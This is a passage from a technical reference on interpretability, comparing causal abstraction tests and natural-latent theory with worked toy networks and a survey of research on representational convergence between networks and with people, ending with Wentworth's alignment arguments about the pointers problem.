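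Another safeguard is to test the mapping on interventions that were not used to find it. Separate test data alone is not enough, because the high scores on untrained networks already came from such data. But when Sutter and colleagues found the mapping with one set of names and tested it with a completely different set, the IIA was low. A mapping that acts as a lookup table has no entries for new names, whereas one that had found a general variable for who was giving the object should still work.

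This kind of test assumes that the network encodes a concept the same way for old and new inputs. A network that used one direction for familiar names and another for unfamiliar ones would fail the test, even if both directions played the right causal role. This limitation is probably acceptable for a claim about shared concepts, since people expect a concept to apply to new cases.

A researcher can also prefer simple mappings and report how the score changes as the mapping becomes more complex. In the larger Pythia model, reversible networks with one or two layers eventually reached 100%, but only after the model had trained for much longer than the eight-layer version needed. Training seems to have made the variable easier to extract. However, treating a simple mapping as evidence assumes that a network stores the concepts it uses in a form that is simpler to read than to compute from scratch.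 This assumption is more plausible for difficult concepts than for easy ones, which a simple mapping might compute by itself.

It is also unclear how to measure simplicity. Researchers faced the same question with probes, small classifiers that predict a concept from a network's activations. According to Sutter and colleagues, those researchers tried controlling for how much a probe could memorise, plotting accuracy against complexity, and measuring the length of the shortest description, but never settled the question.

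A check that takes less work is to run the same search on an untrained copy of the network. If the untrained copy scores just as well, the score is no evidence that training gave the network the concept. The eight-layer mapping fails this check on Pythia, while rotations do much better. The check assumes that random weights don't already make the concept easy to extract. That is reasonable for a concept like who is giving an object to whom, but not for one as simple as the difference between two inputs.

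*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that researchers should make such assumptions part of the claim by stating which causal quantity they want to know, which interventions they consider, and which rival explanations their evidence cannot distinguish. For Llama's multiple-choice answers, the quantity would be how changing the answer's position affects the letter the model outputs. The interventions would be swaps between questions of the tested format, using rotations of one layer. The rival explanations would include any other high-level model that predicts the same outputs under those swaps.

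## Both tests applied to the same small networks

The toy gas is small enough to run both tests by hand on networks that take it as input. This example, constructed for this reference, uses three such networks. S is 1 if the gas is hot and 0 if it is cold. N1 is 1 if the marked particle in the first chunk is moving right, and N2 is defined the same way for the second chunk. So X1 = (S, N1) and X2 = (S, N2), and each of the eight inputs has probability 1/8.

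Networks A and B both output whether the two particles are moving in different directions. This is N1 XOR N2, which is 1 if exactly one of N1 and N2 is 1. Network C outputs whether the gas is hot.

| Network | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| A | S, N1 and N2 | 1 if the N1 and N2 units differ |
| B | N1 AND N2 (1 if both are 1), and N1 OR N2 (1 if at least one is) | 1 if the OR unit is 1 and the AND unit is 0 |
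| C | S | S |

The test for natural latents gives the same result for all three networks. The errors, in bits, are:

| Proposed latent | Mediation error | Redundancy error, X1 | Redundancy error, X2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| N1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| N1 XOR N2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

S passes, as before. N1 fails because the second chunk carries no information about the particle in the first. N1 also doesn't mediate, since the chunks still share S when N1 is known. The answer that A and B compute does even worse. Neither chunk alone carries any information about it, and someone who knows it can work out the complete state of one chunk from the other. Knowing the answer therefore increases the information the chunks share from one bit to two.

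### A concept that is present but unused

A's hidden units together specify both chunks completely, so the layer mediates with no error. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem then guarantees that the layer determines S, which is easy to confirm because one of the units is a copy of S.

For the causal test, the high-level model stores N1 and N2 and then compares them. Suppose the base is a hot gas whose first particle is moving right and second is moving left, (S, N1, N2) = (1, 1, 0), and the source is a cold gas whose particles are both moving left, (0, 0, 0). A outputs 1 on the base. If the researcher sets the N1 unit to its value on the source, both direction units are 0 and the output becomes 0, as the high-level model predicts.

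The prediction is right for every pair, because the network and the high-level model both output the source's N1 XOR the base's N2. There are eight possible bases and eight possible sources, so the IIA is 64/64. The intervention changes the output in 32 of these cases, when the base and source have different values of N1. The high-level model also correctly predicts the network's output for all 64 interventions on the N2 unit, and for all 512 in which the two units take their values from two separate sources.

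Swapping the S unit never changes A's output. So A does not use S to get the answer, even though it contains S and every mediating latent must determine S. A does use N1, but another good predictor of the gas might not contain N1. Passing one test therefore does not guarantee passing the other.

IIA alone would not reveal that S is idle. A high-level model that stores S and then ignores it also scores 64/64 on the S unit, because it correctly predicts that intervening there won't change the output. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, avoided this problem in their experiments on BERT by calculating success rates only from interventions that changed the output. No intervention on the S unit does this, so it would get no credit. They also built a network that is much like A and adds three whole numbers. One hidden unit contains the sum of the first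 two numbers, another the third number, and another the total. A probe can read the first two of these units perfectly, but only the unit containing the total affects the output.

Trained networks can also contain information that their task doesn't require. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found in controlled tests that probes recovered such information with high accuracy.

A high-level model can give S a role and still get every answer right. Suppose a rival model compares N1 with N2, then flips its answer if its stored copy of S differs from the S in the input. Without an intervention, the copy always matches the input, so the model is right on all eight inputs. But it predicts that swapping the S unit will flip A's output whenever the base and source have different values of S, which happens in half of the 64 pairs. The swap never flips A's output, so the rival's IIA on the S unit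 is only 32/64.

A researcher who considered only models like this rival could be misled. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, describe a procedure that runs interventions on which the candidate models disagree and discards the models that predict wrongly. Once the remaining candidates agree about every permitted intervention up to a chosen cost, the procedure stops and certifies their predictions. If the original candidates included a correct model, those predictions are certain to be right. But if the network bypasses a unit that every candidate relies on, the certificate can be invalid without any warning. In their experiments, 20 random extra interventions refuted 69% of such certificates. For A, 20 random swaps of the S unit would miss the rival's mistake only about one time in a million.

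The result for S is conclusive because A has no other copy of S. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022) points out that a network may hold two copies of a property and use only one. Intervening on the unused copy changes nothing, even though the network uses the property. This seems a particular risk for natural latents, since redundancy means each observable supplies its own copy. If a network read S from both chunks but used only the first copy to answer, a researcher who swapped only the second would wrongly conclude that the network did not use S.

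### The same answers without N1

B gives the same answer as A on every input, but its hidden layer contains much less information. The AND and OR units are both 0 if both particles are moving left and both 1 if both are moving right. If the particles are moving in different directions, AND is 0 and OR is 1. The inputs (N1, N2) = (0, 1) and (1, 0) therefore produce the same hidden state, and no function of that state can recover N1. This means the high-level model that describes A is not an abstraction of B under any mapping of this layer.

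A researcher can still calculate an IIA, because the score compares only outputs. Suppose the researcher treats the OR unit as N1. Each cell below shows B's output after the swap, followed by the high-level model's prediction. The labels show N1 and then N2, and omit S because it affects neither result.

| Base | Source 00 | Source 01 | Source 10 | Source 11 | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3 |
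| 01 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3 |
| 11 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2 |

Nine of the 16 cells match. The base and source can each be hot or cold, so each cell stands for four pairs of inputs, and the IIA is 36/64, or 56%. An intervention that did nothing would score 32/64, or 50%.

In the bottom left cell, the swap creates a state that no input produces. The AND unit is 1, as if both particles were moving right, and the OR unit is 0, as if neither were. Four of the 64 interventions create this state, and B outputs 0 in it. If B's output rule were instead "1 if the OR and AND units differ", it would output 1, as the high-level model predicts, and the IIA would rise to 40/64. The IIA would change even though the two rules agree on every state that occurs naturally, so no input could show which one B uses.

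No mapping of this layer can score higher than that. After an interchange intervention, B's output depends only on the hidden states for the base and the source. Bases 01 and 10 have the same hidden state, so with the same source they must lead to the same output. The high-level model predicts opposite outputs for them, so at least one prediction is wrong. The base and the source each have three possible hidden states, and choosing the best output for each of the nine combinations gives at most 10 matches out of 16. This limit holds even for the unrestricted mappings that Sutter and colleagues studied. Their theorem doesn't apply here because it requires different inputs to produce different activations.

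B does have an accurate high-level model of its own, which computes AND and OR and then combines them using B's rule. This model passes all 64 interventions on each unit. Therefore, although A and B behave identically, they need different high-level models.

Khanzadeh and colleagues found that trained image classifiers can also hide such differences. Their networks read images of three handwritten digits in which ink colour was correlated with the size of the digit. The networks made no errors on new images of the same kind. But when the researchers edited a single digit, the networks disagreed with labels based on the digits' shapes 26% of the time. Labels based on colour disagreed with the shape labels equally often.

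A small amount of training can change which high-level model fits a network. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that, like the earlier one with rotated inputs, outputs True only if both of its inputs are True. A high-level model that stores the inputs separately had an IIA of 81.25%. One step of training on an interchange intervention raised this to 100% without changing any of the network's answers.

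A trained network may also fit several descriptions. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, then tested two ways of building XOR from simpler logic gates. Both achieved perfect IIA, through a total of 159 different mappings. When they trained networks of various sizes on simple logic tasks, fewer than 2% of them had exactly one such mapping.

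Some of this variety may be harmless. If A's next layer contained B's two units, the model that stores N1 and N2 would correctly describe one layer, and the model with AND and OR would correctly describe the next. But Méloux and colleagues also count it as a conflict when the same algorithm fits different parts of a network, and they see no agreed way to choose among the candidates.

B's relation to S shows why the translation theorem requires mediation. B's hidden layer contains no information about S, so the chunks still share that one bit. When the particles are moving in different directions, which happens half the time, someone who knows the hidden state can also infer either particle's direction from the other's. This adds half a bit on average, so the mediation error is 1.5 bits, compared with one bit for a layer that stored nothing.

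The bound on the uncertainty about S given B's layer is therefore 1.5 + 0 + 0 = 1.5 bits. Since S has only one bit of entropy, the bound doesn't guarantee that the layer carries any information about S, and in fact it carries none. B answers its own question perfectly, but that doesn't make its hidden layer a good account of how the two chunks are related. The same could be true of any network trained on a narrow task.

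### A network that passes both tests

C's hidden layer contains only S and mediates with no error, so by the theorem it must determine S. The high-level model stores S and outputs it. Swapping the S unit makes C output the source's S in all 64 cases, as predicted, and changes the output in 32 of them. C also confirms that other models of the gas need not contain N1, because C's layer mediates perfectly but leaves a full bit of uncertainty about N1.

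The results of the two tests can change independently. If the two particles always moved in the same direction, each chunk would reveal N1, and every mediating latent would have to determine it, even though A's weights would not have changed. If someone instead rewired A to output S, the N1 unit would become idle, but the probabilities of the observables would stay the same.

| Network and concept | Natural latent? | Result of interventions | What one can say |
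|---|---|---|---|
| A, S | Yes | The output never changes | A's layer must determine S because it mediates, but A doesn't use S to get its answer |
| A, N1 | No | 64/64 | A stores N1 and compares it with N2, but another good predictor of the gas might not have N1 |
| B, S | Yes | B has no S unit to swap | The theorem guarantees nothing because B's layer doesn't mediate, and inspection shows that S is absent |
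| B, N1 | No | At most 40/64 under any mapping | B gets the right answer without N1 in its hidden layer |
| C, S | Yes | 64/64 | Every mediating latent determines S, and C's output depends on its stored copy |

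## What comparisons between networks, and between networks and people, have found

The toy networks are small enough to check completely. For large trained networks, researchers have mostly asked easier questions. Some measure how similar two networks are in which inputs they represent as alike. Others test whether information can be decoded from a network, for example with probes. A few intervene on the activations to test whether the network uses the information, since a network can contain information that it never uses, as network A did with S.

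### Do better models agree more?

Much of the recent work responds to *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), in which Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Their main evidence came from a similarity measure called mutual k-nearest neighbours. They took 1,024 captioned Wikipedia images. For each image, they listed the ten other images that a vision network represents most similarly to it, and they used a language model to list the ten nearest captions to its caption in the same way. The score is the average share of items that appear in both lists, and it was higher for stronger language models.

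The scores themselves are low. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, got 0.135 for the vision network DINOv2 and the language model OpenLlama. The two lists therefore shared 1.35 items out of ten on average, about 14 times as many as chance would produce. Koepke and colleagues then gave both networks far more items to choose from:

| Items to choose from | Score for the ten nearest | Score for the single nearest |
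|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 |

With only 1,024 items, a vision network and a language model may pick the same neighbour for a car because there are few other cars. With millions, the vision network can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same model of car, so their choices differ even though both are sensible. Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 when the pool grew in the same way, so the drop in agreement between vision and language networks isn't just a flaw in the measure.

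The score stays stable as the pool grows if each list always contains the nearest 1% of items. Among a million items, the advantage of stronger language models also disappears when the lists contain only the ten nearest neighbours, and returns when they contain the nearest 1%. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

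They also checked whether the trend continued in newer language models. It partly did when they ranked the models by how well the models predicted ordinary text, but agreement with DINOv2 levelled off when they ranked them by reasoning and knowledge tests. They kept the vision model fixed, so they did not test what happens when language and vision models improve together.

A further experiment used ImageNet photographs with detailed machine-written captions. Longer captions increased the agreement between vision and language models, but only up to 100–250 words. This agreement was 83–92% of the level between two vision networks on a measure dominated by the few largest differences between items, but only 51–58% on a measure that ranks all the distances between items. This fits the claim about broad categories. But agreement within single ImageNet classes, such as one breed of dog, was 77–85%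 of the vision networks' level, compared with about 84% for distances between class averages, so the disagreement is not clearly worse for fine detail.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) pointed out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some similarity measures give large networks high scores even when the networks are unrelated. One such measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the overall arrangement of items in two networks. Its score for unrelated data rises as the number of dimensions grows relative to the number of samples. Depth can also raise scores by chance, because researchers usually report the best-matching pair of layers and deeper networks have more pairs to compare.

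To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions at random among the images and repeated the whole comparison, including the search for the best pair of layers. They then rescaled the scores so that zero is the level that only about 5% of shuffled comparisons exceed. If the uncorrected score were 0.5 and that level were 0.4, the corrected score would be (0.5 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or about 0.17.

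They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA similarity and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, which is still a trend but a much weaker one. When similarity was measured by mutual nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They propose that networks converge on which items are near each other, but not on distances or overall arrangement, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

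Others dispute this reading. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that correcting a maximum over layers can itself remove a trend in CKA, so overall convergence remains an open question. Koepke and colleagues point out that ten neighbours out of 1,024 items is about 1%, a coarse comparison. On their account, the "local" agreement that survives the correction and the "global" agreement that doesn't both reflect the same broad categories. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, since some use only the identity of the neighbours and others use distances.

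None of these scores measures whether one network's latent determines another's, which is the subject of Wentworth and Lorell's theorem. Suppose two networks both store whether a chunk of gas is hot or cold and whether its marked particle is moving left or right. The first multiplies the temperature value by ten, and the second multiplies the direction value by ten. The nearest neighbour of "hot, left" is then "hot, right" in the first network and "cold, left" in the second. Their mutual nearest-neighbour score is zero, although each network's state can be computed exactly from the other's. So a low score is weak evidence against a shared concept. A high score shows that two networks group things in similar ways, but not that either uses those groups to produce its output.

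### Translating between models without paired examples

If two networks contain the same information, it should be possible to translate between them. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried this with text embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model uses to represent whole passages. They trained a translator between each pair of models on a million passages embedded by the first model and a million different passages embedded by the second, so the translator never saw the same passage in both forms.

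The translator had to learn from the overall shape of the two collections. Jha and colleagues trained it to produce embeddings that another network couldn't distinguish from the target model's real ones. They also required that translating an embedding there and back recover the original, and that distances between passages match those in the target model. When they removed any one of these requirements for one pair of models, the translator's accuracy fell from 91% to zero.

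They counted a translation as correct if the target model's own embedding of the passage was closer to it than any other candidate. For pairs of text models built on different base networks, the results were:

| Texts translated | Candidates | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and Wikipedia answers, as in training | 8,192 | 82–100% |
| Tweets | 800 | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1–60% |

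Models built on the same base network needed almost no translation because their embeddings of a passage were already close together. Translation to or from CLIP, a model trained on images and text, was much less reliable, with accuracies from 0 to 72%.

It is surprising that a program could find the translation without a single matched pair, because this requires the two collections of embeddings to have very similar shapes. The existence of a translation is unsurprising, since a function from one collection to the other always exists if each model gives every passage its own embedding. Finding it without matched pairs is stronger evidence of similarity than a neighbour score, at least for text models and familiar kinds of text.

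Jha and colleagues also tested whether an existing method for reconstructing text could decode information from the translated embeddings alone. It revealed something about the content of up to 80% of a sample of 50 emails, depending on the models. They didn't test whether either model uses this information. Their translators were also fragile. They kept the best of several training runs, and accuracy for one pair fell from 81% to 1% when they used 10,000 embeddings from one of the models instead of 50,000. The poor results on medical records could therefore come from the translator's narrow training rather than from a lack of shared structure.

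### One network, two lists of features

Sparse autoencoders re-express a network's activations as a large set of features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that two sets made from the same network can differ greatly. This makes it harder to compare two networks by listing the features in each and looking for matches.

Researchers trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. To test similarity, they matched each feature in one autoencoder with a partner in the other and counted it as shared if the two pointed in nearly the same direction. Only 30% of features were shared for an autoencoder with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, and 42% for a smaller one trained on the language model Pythia 160M. When they compared nine autoencoders for Pythia,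 about 35% of the features in each had no match in any of the other eight.

Some of the unmatched features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest counterpart in the other autoencoder responded to something quite different. Larger autoencoders shared fewer features, while longer training and an older design increased the overlap. The strict matching rule probably understates how much the autoencoders have in common, because a general feature in one may appear as several specific features in the other.

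Since the network was the same in every comparison, the differences came from the method. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder divides up a network's activations in a useful way, but does not give a unique list of what the network contains. So if a feature matches a human's description but appears in only one of two autoencoders, its absence from the other is poor evidence that the network lacks the concept. This is also a reason to make causal claims about a specific set of directions in the network and test them by intervention, whichever method suggested those directions.

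### Swapping states between two networks

The simplest causal comparison is model stitching. A researcher trains a map from one network's activations to another's, feeds the result into the second network's remaining layers, and checks whether the output is still right. But a successful stitch doesn't show that the networks work in the same way. In the toy example, one could stitch network A to network C by copying A's S unit, which A doesn't use, into C, and C would answer perfectly.

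Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, describes a stricter method, which performs interchange interventions between networks. In a simple counting task, each network sees between 1 and 20 objects and must then produce the same number of responses. The comparison works as follows:

1. Learn a rotation for each network that puts the information about the count into a chosen set of coordinates.
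2. Run the two networks on different inputs, say five objects for the first and two for the second.
3. Replace the second network's count coordinates with the first's, reverse the rotation, and let the second network continue.
4. Check whether it now produces five responses.

The swaps must also work from the second network to the first, and between two runs of the same network. This requirement is meant to exclude matches like the one between A and C, because inserting C's value of S into A would never change A's answer. For several networks, the method needs only one rotation per network, whereas stitching needs a map for every pair.

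Grant trained small networks to more than 99.99% accuracy on several number tasks. In one, the number of responses had to equal the remainder after dividing the count by four, and in another, the count rounded to the nearest multiple of three. Comparing the networks, Grant found that recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, can encode numbers differently depending on the task. All the networks could be said to deal with number, but the encoding of a number taken from one could not always play the same role in another.

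This is direct evidence about causal use, but only for simple tasks and a variable the researcher chose in advance. The method also shares the weaknesses of other rotation-based methods, including the unnatural activations that Grant and colleagues later studied in single networks.

Researchers have begun to make causal comparisons between language models. Grant applied the method to versions of a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters and found that it could reveal the difference between those trained to produce toxic text and those that were not. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) studies transfers between different models. It also warns that similarity measures can mislead when a network stores several features in overlapping sets of neurons, which is another reason to test the effects of a transfer directly.

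### Comparing networks with people

Comparisons with people have so far measured similarity. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani et al., 2025) compared how language models group words with human categories from classic psychology experiments. The models' groups broadly matched the human ones, but the models were worse at capturing finer distinctions, such as people's judgement that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. The models also compressed information more aggressively than people do, whereas human categories kept detail that looks inefficient by the same measure.

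Du and colleagues (2025), in *Human-like Object Concept Representations Emerge Naturally in Multimodal Large Language Models*, had models pick the odd one out of three objects. They collected 4.7 million such choices about 1,854 objects and summarised them with 66 dimensions. Many of the dimensions were easy to interpret, and the objects clustered much as they do in human judgements. This is good evidence that the models can reproduce human judgements of similarity, but weaker evidence about how they do so, because a model that has read many descriptions of objects could give human-like answers without using human-like categories for anything else.

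Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, found that ordinary vision networks do not fully capture how people organise concepts, from fine distinctions up to broad categories. They trained a network to imitate human judgements and used it to adjust other vision networks. The adjusted networks matched people better and did better on several machine-learning tasks. Because the researchers trained the networks to match people, the result shows that networks can learn this human structure, but not that they would learn it without such training.

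Comparisons with brain recordings can test the Platonic hypothesis more directly. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) uses the hypothesis to predict that larger models, models trained on a wider range of tasks, and models trained on several kinds of input should each match brain activity more closely. Even if all three predictions hold, a match between activations and recordings would not show that the brain and the model use the matching part in the same way. Grant suggests the counterfactual latent loss, the penalty that keeps altered activations close to natural ones, as a partial remedy when an experimenter can record from one system but not change its state.

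### A shared world or shared data?

Nearly all of these networks learned from photographs, captions and other text that people made. People chose what to photograph and how to describe it, and they mostly recorded things at a human scale. So two networks could agree because they learned the same human habits of selection and description. A network trained on measurements that no person had selected might learn different concepts.

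Shared architecture is another possible cause of the similarity. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters and reports an average CKA of 0.864 before training and 0.612 after it. It concludes that the remaining similarity comes from shared architecture and shared data statistics, not from a common model of reality. The comparison with untrained networks is a valuable check, but these numbers don't establish that conclusion. Training might replace the similarity between random networks with a different kind, in which case the 0.612 would not be a remnant of the original similarity. CKA is also one of the measures that Gröger and colleagues found hard to compare across networks.

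Other critics accept that representations align but question what follows. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) says that inferring an underlying Platonic reality from aligned representations is unmotivated. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that some of the agreement may be spurious correlation, and that a better test would examine what a representation does in the system as a whole. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) considers the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what representations converge to.

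One way to tell the explanations apart is to build an artificial world whose hidden variables are known. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero did this for a method that trains a network to give similar outputs for two views of the same thing and to keep those outputs in a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. The world's hidden variables are also Gaussian, and an unknown function scrambles them into the observations.

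The best possible network provably recovers the hidden variables, up to a rotation, because distorting a variable makes it less predictable from one view to the next. Suppose a variable's values in the two views have a correlation of 0.9. A linear output also has a correlation of 0.9 between the views, but a purely quadratic output has a correlation of 0.9², or 0.81, and a purely cubic one has 0.9³, or about 0.73. Training for agreement between the views therefore favours the linear output.

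In simulations with up to 1,024 hidden variables, the trained networks recovered the variables almost perfectly. These simulations test what information can be decoded from a network when the right answer is known, and they use no human-made data. Two networks trained separately in this way would converge because they had learned about the same world. But Klindt and colleagues also proved that, among the worlds they considered, linear recovery is guaranteed only for Gaussian variables, so convergence here depends on whether the world and the training method suit each other.

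*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) applies similar reasoning to two kinds of data, such as images and text. It proves that networks trained separately on each learn the same representation, up to a rotation, if both kinds of data depict one world and the training treats the same states of that world as equivalent. In an experiment with a single collection of data, training with well-chosen pairs needed 21.6 million samples to reach a level of alignment that ordinary next-word prediction reached with 900 million. The choice of data therefore can't fully explain how much networks agree. However, the researcher chooses the pairs, which is another way human judgement can affect the result.

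These experiments show that a shared world can produce convergence, but not that it explains the agreement between existing models. A more decisive test would be to train one network on human text and another on data that people had not filtered or labelled, such as automatic instrument recordings, then look for the same concepts in both. None of the studies above makes that comparison.

The objection is less damaging to Wentworth and Lorell's theorem than to the Platonic hypothesis, since the theorem already assumes that both agents make the same predictions about the same observables. If two language models make the same predictions about human text, a natural latent of that text should be recoverable from both, whether its structure comes from nature or from culture. The objection does limit how far the result extends, because two models that share a concept over ordinary human text may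 not share it over things that people rarely write about.

### Testing mediation and redundancy directly

No published study seems to calculate a concept's mediation and redundancy errors and then check the theorem's prediction in trained networks. *Natural abstractions*, an overview of the research programme, lists mainly theoretical work, along with the original Platonic paper. A relevant test could exist under another name, since these quantities are common in information theory.

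Parts of the test can already be carried out. If a probe can recover a concept from a network's activations, its accuracy puts an upper limit on how uncertain the concept is given those activations, which is the quantity the theorem bounds. The same method can limit the redundancy error. Suppose the observables are a photograph and its caption, and the proposed latent is which of 1,000 equally common classes the object belongs to. If a program can name the class from the caption 90% of the time, a standard inequality implies that the redundancy error for captions is at most about 1.5 bits, out of a possible 10.

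Mediation is harder to test, because it requires showing that the photograph and caption have nothing else in common once the class is known. Results from Koepke and colleagues suggest that ImageNet classes do not meet this condition. Within a single class, the similarities between items in vision models substantially matched those in language models, which could not happen if photographs and captions were independent given the class. The class label alone is therefore not a natural latent for those photographs and detailed captions. A natural latent would also have to include whatever else the captions describe, such as the object's colour and setting, and the photograph and caption would each have to determine those details almost completely.

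## Applying the tests when one of the two minds is human

Researchers can record and change every activation in a network, but they have far less access to a human mind. Both tests therefore rely on assumptions about that mind that are hard to check.

### What causal abstraction lacks on the human side

A network that passes the test for a high-level model containing temperature may well compute with temperature. But a researcher wrote that model, probably because it seemed a sensible way to do the task. Whether people do the task this way is a separate question for psychology. Geiger and colleagues compare interpretability with cognitive science, where researchers also look for the algorithm that connects a system's inputs to its outputs. The human mind's algorithm is still largely unknown, so a researcher can't just take it as the standard for judging a network.

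*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) argues that most work on human-interpretable representations neglects the human side. Its framework includes the person as an outside observer with a vocabulary of concepts, and defines when a machine's representation aligns with that vocabulary. This makes explicit the assumption that the person has such a vocabulary, but someone still has to find out which concepts are in it.

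Running interchange interventions on a brain would be very difficult. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) mentions some of the nearest equivalents in neuroscience. Brain stimulation excites or suppresses activity in a restricted area, and optogenetics uses light to control genetically modified neurons. These methods can show that an area matters for a task. But to test whether a physicist's brain has a temperature variable, an experimenter would have to give the right neurons the pattern they have when the physicist thinks about a colder gas, without changing anything else.

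Even if the physicist and the network both passed the causal abstraction test for the same high-level model, they might share little else. Geiger and colleagues treat ordinary behavioural testing as a causal abstraction whose high-level model has only an input and an output. The toy networks A and B share a model of this kind, but nobody can use B's hidden layer to recover the particle directions that A stores.

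A more detailed shared model guarantees more, but only about the variables it contains. BERT's apparent entailment variable turned out to be a pair of word representations. A person who stored only a yes-or-no judgement about entailment would fit the same high-level model, but no one could recover the words from that judgement.

Grant's method tests translation by moving states between two networks in both directions. With a person, only one direction looks feasible, from a brain recording into a network. Without the other direction, the test can't rule out matches based on information the brain never uses. For example, a recording might contain the temperature even if the brain wasn't using it for the task, and the network could still answer correctly.

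### What natural latents need from a person

The translation theorem requires less of a person, who only has to agree with the network on observables and have a redundant latent. To show that this latent is equivalent to the network's, the researcher must also show that it mediates.

*Why Care About Natural Latents?* describes agreement on observables in terms of betting. Whenever Alice and Bob try to set up a bet, their odds are about the same. This is a practical check, but people's judgements of probability often differ from a model's. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) compares people with language models on problems where two independent causes can produce the same effect, such as a burglar or an earthquake setting off an alarm. If the alarm has rung, learning that there was an earthquake should lower the estimated probability of a burglary. People lower their estimate too little,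 and they also tend to treat each cause as making the other more likely. Most of the models lowered their estimates more than people did and treated the causes as independent. On problems like these, people and models don't agree on observables, which the theorem requires.

It is also unclear whether the latents people use mediate. Suppose one cause has two effects. If someone knows the cause is present, learning that one effect is absent shouldn't change how likely they think the other is. But in experiments reviewed in *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026), learning this lowered the average estimate from 75.8% to 66.5% when the two effects shared a mechanism.

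People may expect linked things to occur together, or they may imagine the possibilities in a biased way. They may also have a richer causal model than the experimenter assumed. For example, if one effect fails to appear, they may infer that a shared mechanism is broken, which makes the other effect less likely too. Their judgements would then be coherent, but the mediating latent would be the cause together with the state of the mechanism.

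If the two effects are equally likely, a drop of this size amounts to a mediation error of only about 0.01 bits when the cause is present. This would barely affect the bound for two observables, although the dependence among dozens of effects could be much larger. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* also notes that such failures seem less common when people learn the probabilities from experience rather than from a description. Concepts that people have used all their lives may therefore have smaller mediation errors than those in laboratory problems.

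### The case for convergence

In *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Wentworth contrasts two kinds of interpretability. One reduces a network to a simpler equivalent circuit, which he considers conceptually easy, but the circuit's variables could still mean nothing to anyone. The other maps the network's internals to the things in the world that they represent, especially things that people also represent. He thinks this second kind is harder and has most of the value for AI alignment.

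His example is a network that has learned to predict rolls of a loaded die but whose internals are messy. Suppose a researcher finds some activations that mediate between the first 100 rolls and the next 100. Those activations must approximately encode the die's bias, whatever else they encode. Suppose the researcher also finds activations that can be estimated from either set of 100 rolls alone. The bias must determine these, but they may contain only part of the information in it, such as how often the die lands on 1 or 2. Activations with both properties are equivalent to the bias. The researcher can reach this conclusion without guessing what algorithm the network uses.

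The harder kind of interpretability matters most for human values. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth points out that people care about things like friends and trees, which are latents in their models of the world. They don't care directly about the light hitting their eyes, and they valued their friends before anyone had heard of quantum fields. They also care about the actual state of these things, not just their estimate of it. Someone who hopes a missing friend is happy doesn't want to be fooled into believing it. The pointers problem is to work out what, if anything, such a latent corresponds to in the world or in another agent's model.

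Sometimes a human concept has no counterpart in an accurate model of the world. A person can care about the happiness of ghosts, for example, but an accurate model contains no ghosts. An AI trying to help this person would inherit their mistakes if it used their model, but the things they care about may not be defined in its own.

Asking people what they want doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an AI shows someone pictures of several possible worlds and asks for a ranking. One world contains a genocide that none of its pictures show, so the person ranks it highly. Another gets a low ranking because its pictures include a news report about mass graves. The AI may conclude that people want genocides kept out of the news. It could instead ask the person to rank descriptions of actions it might take. But people can't foresee all the consequences of an action, and they may lack the concepts to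 understand it, just as premodern people would not have understood genetic engineering. Observing people's choices doesn't reveal their preferences about things those choices can't affect, such as the happiness of strangers they will never meet.

Natural latents offer a partial solution. Wentworth argues that even an alien could recognise trees as a pattern, because examining one tree reveals something about others. If a concept that people care about passes the test and the AI meets the theorem's conditions, the AI's model must contain a counterpart of it. The AI's goals would then have to depend on that counterpart, and knowing the concept only as something people talk about would not be enough.

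### The case for faithfulness

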